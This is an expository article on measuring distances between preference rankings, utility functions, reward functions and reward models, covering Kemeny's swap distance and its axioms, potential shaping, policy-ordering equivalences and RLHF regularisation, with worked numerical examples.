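# Measuring the distance between rankings, utility functions and reward functions

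## What is being compared and what the distance is for

A value specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are better than others. It can be a ranking, a utility function, a reward function or a trained reward model. Two specifications of the same wishes, such as a user's own ranking and the reward model a developer has fitted to it, usually differ somewhere. A distance is a rule that turns this difference into one number.

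Two groups of researchers have worked on such rules, and they seldom cite each other. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one, have measured distances between rankings since the mathematician John Kemeny's work in 1959. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train software agents to earn reward, took up the question six decades later. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed what they believed to be the first way to compare two reward functions numerically without training an agent on either.

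### The forms a preference can take

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the user likes *a* best, *b* almost as much, and *c* not at all. The simplest record of these preferences is a ranking, with *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. This ranking is total, meaning that it compares every pair of answers.

A utility function adds strength of preference to a ranking. Suppose the three answers *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. In expected utility theory, the better of two lotteries, which are gambles with known odds, is the one with the higher average utility. A utility of 0.9 for *b* therefore means that the user is indifferent between *b* for certain and a gamble that yields *a* nine times in ten and *c* otherwise. It also means that the user prefers *b* for certain to an even chance of *a* or *c*, which has an average utility of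 0.5. The ranking alone doesn't determine this preference, because if *b* had a utility of 0.1, the ranking would be the same but the user would prefer the gamble.

A reward function is the usual way to specify a task that unfolds over many steps. It assigns a number to each transition, which is a combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. A robot in a maze might get 10 for the move that takes it through the exit and −1 for every other move.

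Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train one. A reward model, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it, is a network that takes a text and outputs a single number for its quality. The training data are mostly pairs of answers with a label for the better one. To get from scores to labels a developer needs a preference model, which outputs the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r* is the score,

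P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))].

Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 give *a* a 52.5% chance of being preferred to *b* and a 73% chance of being preferred to *c*. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. People may not actually choose this way, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists several alternative preference models. In one, the probability depends on how far each course of action falls short of the best available one.

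### Policies, returns and regret

The formal setting for reward functions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the maze, the states are the squares, the actions are moves in the four directions, and a slippery floor would change the transition probabilities.

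A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state ("at a junction, go left 80% of the time"). Following it produces a sequence of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and the discounted return of the sequence is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1. The value of a policy, written *J*(π), is its average return over all possible random outcomes. The policy ordering ranks all policies by this value.

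The three answers fit the same framework as a process with only one step. The question is the state, the answers are the actions, and a policy is a set of probabilities for giving *a*, *b* or *c*. A policy is therefore a lottery, and its value is its expected utility. "Always answer *b*" ranks above "toss a coin between *a* and *c*" because the utility of *b* is higher than the average of the other two. Utility functions over lotteries and reward functions are closely related, and much of what holds for one also holds for the other.

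Regret is the value lost, as measured by the true specification, when acting on a different one. Giving *b* when *a* was available loses 0.1, and giving *c* loses 1. The size of a loss is hard to interpret without a scale, since a loss of 10 is severe if policies range in value from 0 to 12 but trivial if they range from 0 to 10,000. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable values. In this example the gap is 1, so the regrets remain 0.1 and 1.

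### Why the obvious distance fails

Skalse and colleagues reject Euclidean distance, the measure most people think of first, as unsatisfactory. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. To see the problem, let *R* be the true utilities of the three answers, (1, 0.9, 0). The Euclidean distance from *R* to 100*R* is about 133, even though both put all policies in the same order and maximising one also maximises the other. The distance between 0.01*R* and −0.01*R* is about 0.027, some five thousand times smaller, but they reverse the order of every pair of policies that differ in value, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

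Rescaling both lists to the same length before subtracting fixes this case, but other differences also leave the policy ordering unchanged. Potential shaping, for example, adds a term that cancels out over a whole sequence of steps. Scale also matters for some purposes. *R* and 100*R* are equivalent as descriptions of what to maximise, but they make very different predictions about what people will say they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, *R* gives *a* a 52.5% chance of being chosen over *b*, while 100*R* gives it a 99.995% chance.

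A useful distance has to give zero to some pairs of specifications that are not numerically equal, so it cannot be a metric in the strict sense. A metric is never negative, is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from *x* to *z* is at most the distance from *x* to *y* plus that from *y* to *z*), and is zero only between an object and itself. A pseudometric need not meet the last condition. Difference in altitude is a pseudometric on towns, because two different towns at the same height are at distance zero. Gleave and colleagues chose pseudometrics for this reason, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) repeats the argument.

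The triangle inequality also helps when the true reward is hard to query. Gleave and colleagues propose building a stand-in once, within a small distance ε of the true reward. Any later candidate at distance *d* from the stand-in is then at most *d* + ε from the true reward, so we can bound its distance without querying the true reward again.

Many pseudometrics remain, and one way to choose among them is an axiomatic characterisation, which states requirements (axioms) that any acceptable distance must meet and proves that exactly one distance meets them all. Kemeny did this for rankings with five axioms, including neutrality (relabelling the options leaves distances unchanged) and betweenness (distances add up along a path of compromises from one ranking to the other). *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) showed that four axioms suffice for rankings without ties, and *A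 re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2018) proved the same with ties allowed. This method is attractive because anyone who dislikes the resulting distance has to name the axiom they reject.

### Two uses

No single distance can capture every difference between two rankings or two reward functions. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) argues that two preferences can differ in several respects, and that it is unreasonable to expect one function to be sensitive to all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines distances between rewards that each ignore certain differences. One, which concerns planning, is zero when two rewards have the same optimal policies. Another is zero when two rewards differ only at a step that no policy ever reaches. The right choice depends on what the distance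 is used for, and two uses matter most.

One use of a distance is auditing a reward model, a network that scores answers. The auditor wants to know how its scores differ from a standard or from another network's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". An auditor would want a distance that reflects this difference, whether or not it has caused any harm yet.

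The other use is bounding regret. A designer accepts that the learned reward is wrong and asks how much true reward an agent could lose by optimising it. For this purpose, a small distance should guarantee a small loss, and the distance should ignore differences that could not lead to a loss under any policy.

Both uses seem to require the ground truth, which is rarely known outside benchmarks. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result several methods reach is more likely to be correct. The case of "Love" and "Freedom" seems a reason for some caution, since reward models that share a base model may well agree because they inherited the same bias.

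### Why not train a policy and watch it?

Before 2020, researchers mostly judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy did. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It is appealing because good behaviour is the end goal, but it takes a lot of compute and can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) give a fair idea of how expensive it is to compare reward models by training with them. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter language model separately with each of nine reward models, put the results on a public comparison site for six days and collected 12,190 human votes. They stopped at nine because of the cost. They acknowledge that the resulting order of the reward models holds for one base model and one training algorithm.

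A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the training fails. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced one in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They treated a high-quality reward model as the true reward, then squeezed its scores together while keeping their order, so that the resulting model still ranked every pair of answers correctly. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on it, the true reward rose significantly more slowly than it did under learned reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own outputs. This kind of training depends on differences in score among the answers the policy is likely to give, and if those differences are slight, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance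 of the scores. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models even worked better than training on the true reward itself, so a comparison of the trained policies at that point would have ranked the true reward below an approximation of it.

How good a reward function appears also depends on the policy trained on it. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in the same training procedure, and some that scored near the top of their benchmark improved the policy little because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Gleave and colleagues learned a reward and a policy together from demonstrations in a maze. That policy earned a true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. Another policy, trained from scratch on the same learned reward in the same maze, earned −27.3.

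False positives are the more worrying error for safety. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour in a given environment, and only a few of them match what the user wants. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states in the order A, B, C and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. They also built a small grid in which two different rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, so a tester who saw only that case would judge the rewards equivalent. When the floor is slippery, one of the rewards makes it better to accept a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff that carries a penalty of 4, and the optimal policies differ.

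Testing a reward function on held-out data takes fewer resources, but Skalse and colleagues object that this checks the reward only on the kind of data in the test set. Optimising the reward moves the policy towards other data, where the function's scores may no longer reflect the true reward.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model, and recommends using both kinds of evaluation. That seems right when one policy will run in one known setting. A distance also cannot replace a training run. Razin's squeezed reward model would be at distance zero from the true reward on any measure that compares only rankings, yet it was still poor for training a policy. But a training run shows only what one policy did in one setting, while an auditor needs to assess the reward itself, and a bound on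 regret has to cover policies that nobody has trained.

### Three answers and two models

Return to the answers *a*, *b* and *c*, and suppose that a developer has two candidate reward models.

| Answer | True utility | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| *b* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Model 1 swaps the two good answers. Model 2 has the best answer right but swaps the other two, the same mistake as in the example of states A, B and C. Euclidean distance puts Model 1 at 0.14 from the truth and Model 2 at 1.27, nine times as far. The rollout method puts Model 1 further away, because a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer picks *b* under Model 1 and loses 0.1, but picks *a* under Model 2 and loses nothing. If *a* were unavailable, the policy would lose nothing under Model 1 and 0.9 under Model 2. In the rankings alone, each model reverses one pair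 of neighbours. Which model is further from the truth therefore depends on the measure and, for the rollout method, on which answers are available.

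## Deciding which differences count as zero

Before choosing a distance formula, we have to decide which pairs of specifications should be at distance zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats two reward functions as equivalent for a given purpose, such as computing an optimal policy, if they give the same result. Similarly, if two reward functions would generate identical data, no amount of that data can tell them apart. A data source is good enough for a purpose when any two reward functions it cannot distinguish are also equivalent for that purpose.

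Some equivalences are coarse, meaning that they merge many specifications, and others are fine.

### Rankings and utilities

A ranking contains only the order of the options, so two utility functions give the same ranking exactly when some increasing transformation turns one into the other. For example, changing the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* from 1, 0.9 and 0 to 1000, 2 and −5 leaves the ranking unchanged.

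Preferences over lotteries leave much less freedom. A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds a constant. Each lottery's average utility changes in the same way, so the ranking of lotteries is preserved. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other transformation always preserves it. In the example, the user is indifferent between *b* and the nine-in-ten gamble on *a*, so the utility of *b* is nine tenths of the way from that of *c* to that of *a*. We can pick any two numbers for *a* and *c*, as long as *a* gets the higher one, and they determine the number for *b*. Picking them sets a zero point and a unit, as on a temperature scale.

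Which utility functions a set of comparisons can distinguish depends on the mistakes people make. If someone always picks the better of two answers, their choices reveal only the order. But people who follow the Bradley–Terry formula make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can carry more information than error-free ones. They add that this relies on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise, and real labellers are unlikely to match the formula that closely.

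### Potential shaping

In a task with many steps, a reward function can change in more complicated ways without any effect on which policies are better. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the best-known case. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

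Along a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the added terms contribute the following to the discounted return:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(*s*₁) and γ²Φ(*s*₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After *n* steps only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as *n* grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Every policy's value therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, and the policy ordering doesn't change.

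If one square in the maze has a potential of 10, all the others have 0, and γ = 0.9, then moving onto that square adds 9 to the robot's reward. Moving off it one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel.

Bonuses without this structure can reward an agent for never reaching its goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth for ever and gain 1 each time. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. In a 1998 experiment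 that Klassen quotes, an agent rewarded for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if we know nothing about the environment, potential shaping is the only term we can add to every reward function without ever changing the optimal policies. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened this result in *Calculus on MDPs*. They showed that shaping is still the only safe addition when we know that some transitions are impossible, such as walking through a wall. Their result requires that whenever two next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions that lead to them.

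In tasks that never end, adding a constant *c* to every reward is a special case of shaping. Gleave and colleagues give the potential that produces it, which is *c*/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each reward. In tasks that end, the final state must have potential zero, because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no later step will cancel whatever is left over. A constant shift breaks this rule and can reverse what the robot should do. In the original maze, with 10 for leaving and −1 for every other move, the robot should leave as soon as it can. If 3 is added to every reward, leaving earns 13, while wandering for ever earns 2 per step, worth 20 in total, so the robot should stay inside.

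### Successor redistribution and the policy ordering

Changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes is also harmless if the expected reward of each action in each state stays the same. This is called successor redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers). Suppose a move on a slippery floor succeeds 80% of the time, and the reward is 0 either way. If we change the reward to 1 for a success and −4 for a slip, the expected reward is still 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so no policy's value changes. The rewards of impossible transitions can change freely, because those transitions have probability 0.

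In a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two reward functions order policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The reasoning resembles the argument for lotteries. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's weight is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes it. Two reward functions can therefore rank all policies the same way only if the values under one are a positive multiple of the values under the other, plus a constant. Rescaling supplies the multiple, and shaping and redistribution, alone or together, are the only changes that add the same constant to every policy's value. For the three answers,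 the theorem reduces to the rule for utilities. A potential of −5 on the question adds 5 to the reward of every answer, and redistribution changes nothing because each answer leads to a single outcome.

Shaping is safe whatever the transition probabilities are, but redistribution is safe only for the probabilities used to compute the averages. Suppose the redistributed rewards are 1000 for a success and −4000 for a slip, which still average 0 on the slippery floor. If the floor dries a little and moves succeed 81% of the time, the average rises to 50, which is more than the reward for leaving the maze. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, redistribution under the old probabilities can produce any expected reward under the new ones.

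Shaping has a similar weakness when the discount factor changes. A potential of 1000 on one square, built for γ = 0.9, adds 900 to the reward on entry and subtracts 1000 on exit. These cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.91 the subtraction comes to 910 after discounting, so each visit wrongly lowers the return by 10.

Which equivalence to use therefore depends on whether we know the environment and expect it to stay the same. If so, we can use all three transformations. Otherwise, we should leave out redistribution, as Gleave and colleagues do, and accept that some pairs of reward functions with the same policy ordering will be a positive distance apart.

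### Same optimum, different ordering

A designer who only wants the best policy might prefer a coarser equivalence that merges all reward functions with the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate describe the changes this allows. Each state can be given any new value, as long as the rewards are set so that the best actions in that state achieve exactly that value, counting the discounted value of what follows. All other actions must fall short, by any amount. For the three answers, *a* has to stay on top and the others can have any lower scores, so utilities of (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0, 0.9) and (1, −1000, 0.99) all become equivalent.

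The second is Model 2 from the earlier table. It makes the same mistake as the agent in Gleave and colleagues' example, which learned the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C. Both orders have the same optimal policy, but their policy orderings differ because a policy ordering also ranks "go to B" against "go to C". An equivalence that compares only optimal policies gives the two orders a distance of zero as long as A is reachable, even though comparing their policy orderings would distinguish them.

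Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. In that environment, a policy is just the probability of taking the better action, so the better action determines the whole ordering of policies.

The coarser equivalence is enough if a planner computes an exact optimum in an environment that never changes, because the order of the inferior policies then has no practical effect. But training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest preserving the entire ordering. That seems the better default for safety work, where systems are rarely used in the same environment they were tested in.

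### What language model training can and cannot see

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If we add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, these differences stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls two reward models equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

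In the terms used above, adding a constant for each prompt is potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state. These constants cannot affect which policy is better, because a policy doesn't choose its prompts. But because of them, we can't conclude that a poem with a score of 3 is a better answer to its prompt than a proof with a score of 2 is to its own. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the formula allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would determine the differences between the constants, leaving only one constant for the whole reward model undetermined.

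Scale is another matter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train on such scores, the developer does not simply maximise reward. The objective also contains a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. As Rafailov and colleagues write it, the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of the logarithm of π/π₀. The best policy for a prompt *x* gives an answer *y* the probability

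π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, so it has no effect. Multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

For example, suppose the reference model outputs *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%. Let β = 1, and let *R* again be the utilities (1, 0.9, 0).

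| Reward used | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| *R* | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| 10*R* | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.01% |
| 100*R* | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |

These rewards have the same policy ordering, and a scale-invariant distance between any two of them is zero. Yet the user gets the useless answer *c* more than a third of the time under *R* and about once in 8,000 times under 10*R*. The most likely answer also changes, from *b* under 10*R* to *a* under 100*R*, because the reference model gives *b* a higher probability than *a* and only a large enough multiple of *R* outweighs that.

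A larger scale is an improvement here because *R* is the true utility, but that isn't always the case. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. If the reward model is flawed, a larger scale moves the policy further toward answers whose scores may be wrong.

The result also holds for other penalties. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the best policy for a broad family of them. Adding a constant to the reward for each prompt never changes this policy, but the policy does depend on the reward's scale. Skalse and Abate show something similar for tasks with many steps. If the agent gets a fixed bonus for acting randomly, two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution, not by scale.

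Scale becomes irrelevant again if the developer tunes β separately for each reward model, since the formula depends only on the ratio of *r* to β. An auditor should find out how the developer sets β before choosing a distance. If β is the same for every reward model, a distance that ignores scale will miss a difference in behaviour.

### Too fine and too coarse in practice

An equivalence that is too fine raises false alarms. Suppose two reward models score *a*, *b* and *c* as 1, 0.9 and 0 on each of two prompts, but the first model adds 5 to every score on one prompt and the second adds 5 to every score on the other. They predict identical preferences and have the same best policy, but an auditor who pools the six pairs of scores will find a correlation of −0.94 and may well report that the models want opposite things. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt before comparing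 raises the correlation to 1.

Treating rewards as equivalent when they differ only by potential shaping can hide differences that matter for some purposes. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with a limited field of view to cross a small grid containing a line of lava that had one gap. They compared the plain reward, given only at the goal, with shaped versions whose potential was minus the distance to the goal. When they measured distance along the shortest open path, the agents learned faster than with the plain reward. When they used straight-line distance, there was no detectable gain in learning speed, and more than twice as many episodes ended in the lava early in training.

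The rule about final states explains why. Falling into lava ends the episode, so the lava has potential zero, while every square short of the goal has a negative potential. Halfway along, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, and the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent falls into the lava or reaches the goal, so reaching the goal is still the better policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward.

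The cancellation was also slightly incomplete. The experiment cut episodes off after 324 steps, which leaves a remainder of up to 4% of the largest potential. That is too small to matter much for a bound on regret, so for that purpose the shaped and plain rewards should be at or very near distance zero. But for someone training a physical robot that can break, the difference in early failures might matter more than anything else about the reward.

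## Counting disagreements between two rankings

If only the order of the options matters, the simplest distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. If *abc* means the ranking with *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, then *abc* and *cba* disagree about all three pairs, so their distance is 3. *abc* and *bac* disagree only about *a* and *b*, so their distance is 1.

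The number of disagreements is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, so we need at least as many swaps as there are disagreements. We never need more, because as long as the two rankings differ, the first contains two neighbours that the second puts the other way round, and swapping them removes one disagreement. This is why the number is called the swap distance, though Kendall tau distance and Kemeny distance are also common names. Can and Storcken list nine names and trace the idea back to 1750.

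Kemeny's version also covers ties. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, write it as

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ |*x*ᵢⱼ − *y*ᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of options *i* and *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *X* puts *i* above *j*, −1 if it puts *i* below *j*, and 0 if it ties them. A pair in opposite orders adds 2, and a pair that only one of the rankings ties adds 1. If (*ab*)*c* is the ranking that ties *a* and *b* above *c*, it is at distance 1 from *abc* and 1 from *bac*. For strict rankings, which have no ties, the formula gives twice the number of swaps, but this is only a change of unit.

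Raw counts of disagreements are hard to compare between lists of different lengths. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) rescales the count to 1 − 2*d*/(*n*(*n* − 1)) for *n* options, where each reversed pair adds 2 to *d*. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 1/3 for *abc* and *bac*. Pairwise accuracy, the usual benchmark score for reward models, expresses the same count as the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is 2/3 in this example.

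### Kemeny's five axioms

Instead of counting pairs, we could set the distance to 1 whenever two rankings differ at all, or compare each option's position in the two rankings. *Mathematics without Numbers* (Kemeny, 1959) narrows the choice of distance with five requirements.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The distance is a metric in the strict sense | *d*(*X*, *Y*) ≥ 0; *d*(*X*, *Y*) = 0 only if *X* = *Y*, and always then; *d*(*X*, *Y*) = *d*(*Y*, *X*); *d*(*X*, *Z*) ≤ *d*(*X*, *Y*) + *d*(*Y*, *Z*) |
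| Betweenness | Distances add up along a path of compromises | *d*(*X*, *Z*) = *d*(*X*, *Y*) + *d*(*Y*, *Z*) if *Y* is between *X* and *Z* |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the options leaves distances unchanged | *d*(π*X*, π*Y*) = *d*(*X*, *Y*) for every relabelling π |
| Reducibility | Deleting options that both rankings arrange identically at the top or bottom leaves the distance unchanged | *d*(*X*, *Y*) = *d*(*X*ₘ, *Y*ₘ), where *X*ₘ and *Y*ₘ keep only the options in between |
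| Normalisation | The smallest positive distance is 1 | min *d*(*X*, *Y*) = 1 over all *X* ≠ *Y* |

Betweenness can be defined by treating a ranking as a set of statements of the form "*x* is at least as good as *y*". A ranking *Y* is between *X* and *Z* if it contains every statement they share and no statement that both lack. For example, *abc* and *bca* agree only that *b* is better than *c*. The ranking *bac* is between them because it also puts *b* above *c*, while *acb* is not because it puts *c* above *b*.

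The number of disagreements is a metric on rankings. If we apply it to utility functions by first converting each to its ranking, it is only a pseudometric, because different utility functions with the same ranking have distance zero.

### Why only the swap count is left

Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, prove for strict rankings that the axioms leave only one distance. The main step concerns the distance from *abc* to *cba*, which we can cover by two routes:

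*abc* → *bac* → *bca* → *cba*

*abc* → *acb* → *cab* → *cba*

Neither route swaps the same two options twice, so every ranking along the way lies between those before and after it. By betweenness, the total distance is the sum of the steps on either route. By neutrality, swapping the options in the top two positions always adds the same distance, *t*, because relabelling the options turns any such swap into any other. Likewise, swapping those in the bottom two positions always adds the same distance, *u*. The first route swaps the top two, the bottom two and the top two again, so its length is 2*t* + *u*. The second starts at the bottom, and its length is *t* + 2*u*. Both lengths equal the total distance, so *t* = *u*.

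In a longer ranking, the same argument works for any three consecutive positions, so every swap of neighbours adds the same amount to the distance. Any distance is then this amount times the number of swaps, and normalisation sets the amount to 1.

When ties are allowed, the ranking (*ab*)*c* is between *abc* and *bac*. Exchanging the labels *a* and *b* turns *abc* into *bac* and vice versa but leaves (*ab*)*c* unchanged, so by neutrality (*ab*)*c* is halfway between them. The smallest positive distance is therefore half a swap. Normalisation sets this distance to 1, so a full swap counts as 2 in Kemeny's formula.

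This argument never uses reducibility, which is why four axioms are enough. The original proof, which Kemeny and Laurie Snell published in 1962, relied on it in almost every lemma. Can and Storcken, who proved Farnoud and colleagues' conjecture that reducibility is redundant even with ties, also showed that none of the other four axioms is:

- Without betweenness, all different rankings could be at distance 1 from each other.
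- Without neutrality, disagreements involving one favoured option could count double.
- Without normalisation, we could double every distance.
- Without the metric axiom, the distance from *X* to *Y* could differ from the distance from *Y* to *X*.

Farnoud and colleagues looked at reducibility because they wanted changes near the top of a list to count for more. In a list of the ten best cities to live in, swapping Melbourne and Vienna in first and second place seems a bigger change than swapping Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth, yet the swap distance is 1 in both cases. Dropping reducibility still gives the swap distance, even though reducibility looks like the cause because it makes the position of a disagreement irrelevant.

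Weighting swaps by position requires weakening the betweenness axiom. If a top swap had weight 2 and a bottom swap had weight 1, the two routes from *abc* to *cba* would have lengths 5 and 4, and the distance cannot equal both. Farnoud and colleagues therefore require distances to add up along at least one route rather than all of them.

### Majority rule as the nearest relation

Betweenness connects distance to majority rule. Kemeny used his distance to summarise many people's rankings by the median ranking, the one with the smallest total distance from them all. A simpler summary is the majority relation, which puts one option above another whenever more than half of the people do. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021), in *Is the preference of the majority representative?*, prove that the majority relation always has the smallest total distance from people's rankings if and only if the distance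 satisfies betweenness.

To see why betweenness is enough, suppose that 33 out of 60 people prefer *a* to *b*, but a summary ranking puts *b* above *a*. Reversing this pair moves the summary closer to the rankings of those 33 people and further from the other 27. Betweenness implies that each distance changes by the same amount, so the total distance falls. We can repeat this for each pair until the summary agrees with every majority.

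The proof in the other direction is shorter. Suppose betweenness fails: *Y* is a compromise between *X* and *Z*, but *d*(*X*, *Y*) + *d*(*Y*, *Z*) is greater than *d*(*X*, *Z*). Take two people, one with ranking *X* and one with ranking *Z*. Neither side has a majority on the pairs they disagree about, so *Y* counts as a majority relation. But the total distance from *Y* to the two people's rankings is greater than the total distance from *X*, which is 0 + *d*(*X*, *Z*).

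Spearman's distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in position, fails in this way. For two people with rankings *abc* and *cba*, the compromise *bac* has a total distance of about 3.86 from the two rankings, while adopting either person's ranking gives about 2.83. Bhattacharya and Gravel show that the distances that avoid this failure are those that assign a positive weight to each possible difference between two relations and add up the weights of the differences that occur. Kemeny's distance is the case with equal weights.

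Their theorem allows the summary to be any relation that compares every pair, even a circular one. This matters because majorities can go round in circles. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives an example with 60 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| *abc* | 23 |
| *bca* | 17 |
| *cab* | 10 |
| *cba* | 8 |
| *bac* | 2 |

Majorities prefer *a* to *b* (33 to 27), *b* to *c* (42 to 18) and *c* to *a* (35 to 25). This circular relation has 70 disagreements with the voters, the fewest possible. Among rankings, *bca* has the fewest, 76. It overrides only the narrowest majority, the one for *a* over *b*.

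With three options, we can find the nearest strict ranking by checking all six by hand, but the search is hard for long lists. Kawashima and Sukegawa note that the problem is NP-hard even with only four rankings to combine, so no known method is fast in every case. Romano and colleagues report that exact methods still take a lot of computation for a few hundred options, especially when the people disagree a lot. An auditor only needs to measure the distance between two given rankings, which is easy.

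Counting swaps also has a statistical justification. Suppose one ranking is correct and people judge each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half, independently of all other judgements. Each additional disagreement with the correct ranking then multiplies the probability of a person's answers by (1 − *p*)/*p*. Grossi shows that the ranking with the smallest total swap distance from people's answers is therefore the most likely to be correct.

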